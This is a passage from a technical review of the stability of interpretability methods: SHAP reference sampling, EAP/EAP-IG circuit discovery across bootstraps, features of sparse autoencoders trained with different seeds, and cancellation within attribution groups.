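They also compared graphs for the same prompt at neighbouring layers. From the early middle layers onwards, the Jaccard index was about 0.9. Some overlap is expected, because a graph for one layer can include most of the features available to a graph for the previous layer. For comparison, the average index between the truthfulness and reasoning graphs for the same prompt never exceeded 0.07, whichever layers they came from.

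One of their experiments did remove whole sets of features, on Gemma 2 2B. Removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed that token every time but hardly changed the probe's score. The experiment shows what a set of features does, but the sets were different for each prompt, so it doesn't show whether a fixed group would have a stable score.

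### Measured effects of changing the reference data or the sample

SHAP's scores depend on which reference examples an analyst draws, and on how many. For a linear model, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. The marginal score of feature $j$ is $\beta_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is its average over $m$ reference examples. Its standard error is

$$\frac{|\beta_j|\,\sigma_j}{\sqrt m},$$

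where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation. With $\beta_j = 2$, $\sigma_j = 1$ and 100 examples, this is 0.2. Halving it requires 400 examples.

Whether a group's score is more precise than its members' scores depends on how the members are related. Suppose four features have equal scores, each with a standard error of 0.1. If the features are independent, their total has a standard error of 0.2, and its relative error is half that of a single feature. If they are copies, the errors add up to 0.4, and the relative error is the same as for a single feature. The groups that protect best against retraining the model are groups of copies, so they do little to reduce this error.

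SAE features need more reference examples because most are rarely active. If a feature is active on 1% of prompts, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 100 reference prompts contains no active examples. Resampling the feature from that set would be the same as setting it to zero. A second analyst whose reference prompts happened to include two active examples would be computing Owen values for a different game.

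The most detailed measurements inside language models are for circuits, subsets of a network's connections that appear to produce a behavior. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing the signal on a connection with its value on a contrasting prompt. A variant, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients. Both methods score single connections, not groups.

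In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of patching each connection varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the average. This is real variation in how the model works, not measurement error. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates was often larger than their average.

They then used EAP-IG to find circuits in three models and repeated the search after changing the prompts in three ways. A bootstrap creates a new dataset by drawing at random from the old one, with repetition allowed.

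| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same general kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Surprisingly, bootstrapping changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, but the averages aren't fully comparable because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

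Using a score cutoff to choose which connections to include makes small differences in scores look larger. If an effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its average, its mean over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of about 5% of that average. That can push a connection across the cutoff if its score is already close. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap measure counts all connections equally and could miss a stable core.

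Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. On a task about comparing years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting stability over at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest requiring a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable.

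Better methods may remove some of this instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), circuits found with a method called CEAP on resampled data overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and were about equally faithful. In the same experiments, differently worded prompt templates activated distinct circuits. Averaging over several templates may therefore mix several mechanisms, and the result will depend on how many prompts of each kind are in the sample.

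Different methods also disagree on the same data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC, another method for finding circuits. The Jaccard index between their circuits was 0.598 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.281 in one with 1.4 billion. But at the same size as ACDC's circuits, EAP-IG's kept only 2% to 15% of the original accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. The low overlap in those models therefore reflects EAP-IG's failure as well as any ambiguity about the circuit.

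### Measured effects of retraining the SAE

Comparing scores across SAEs trained with different random seeds requires first matching their features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes several ways to do this. One counts the features whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of some feature in the other SAE. A stricter method pairs features one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions, and requires the two pairings to agree.

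Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even with the same number of active features.

This doesn't mean that 70% of the credit would change. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a new SAE. The features that usually reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

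The same study comes closest to testing groups. In a synthetic model, SAEs trained with different seeds found different individual features, but the features covered the same low-dimensional subspace (all the vectors that can be made by combining certain directions). Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that unstable features reflect a real structure that each SAE divides differently.

A small example shows how this could affect attribution. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, the current activation is $(3,1)$, and the model's output is the sum of the two coordinates. One SAE learns the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another learns $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

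| | First feature's score | Second feature's score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second SAE | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both SAEs reproduce the activation exactly, so the group's score under zero ablation is the same. The individual scores differ, even though each feature in the first SAE matches one in the second under the 0.7 rule, with a cosine similarity of 0.707. A high proportion of matched features therefore doesn't guarantee similar scores.

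Group scores would carry over to a retrained SAE only if an analyst could find the corresponding groups in it. If a label-based method assigned one of the new features to a different concept, both groups' scores could change. Gerasimov and colleagues studied the subspaces but did not compute attribution scores for them, so it is unknown how often scores would change this way in a real language model.

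### Stability costs detail

Making an attribution less specific is an easy way to make it stable. ERIG's temperature setting controls how equally it divides credit among pixels. When Myana and colleagues raised the temperature, the noise in the maps kept falling. But the maps were best at ranking pixels and outlining objects at a temperature of about 3, and became less useful above that. At a very high temperature, every pixel would get nearly the same score, whatever the image showed.

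Merging groups has a similar effect. If all the features are in one group, its score is as stable as the output, but calculating it doesn't require examining any of the features.

The scores of smaller groups can also hide the effects of their members. Suppose the output is $5a - 5b$, both features equal 1, and removed features are set to 0. The features score 5 and −5, so the group $\{a,b\}$ scores 0. Removing both features would indeed leave the output unchanged, but removing $a$ alone would lower it by 5, and removing $b$ alone would raise it by 5. The model therefore uses both features even though their group scores 0. Such groups could easily arise in practice, for example from a clustering method that ignores the sign of correlations, as Dixit and colleagues' method did.

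Cancellation also makes stability harder to judge. If the two scores grew from 5 and −5 to 8 and −8, the group's score would stay at 0 and appear stable. If only the first changed, from 5 to 5.1, the group's score would go from 0 to 0.1. This absolute change is small, but the relative measure would be infinite because the original score was 0.

An analyst could report the sum of the members' absolute scores next to the group's score. In this example they would be 10 and 0, which shows that the members' scores cancel. However, the sum of absolute scores has only the weaker bound of $2Ls$, and it can differ greatly between models that behave identically on real data. For the models $x_1$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$, whose two inputs are identical on real data, the sum is 1 and 21 respectively under marginal removal. Ablating each member separately in the intact network is a more direct check and needs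 only one extra run per member, although self-repair may hide some of the effects.
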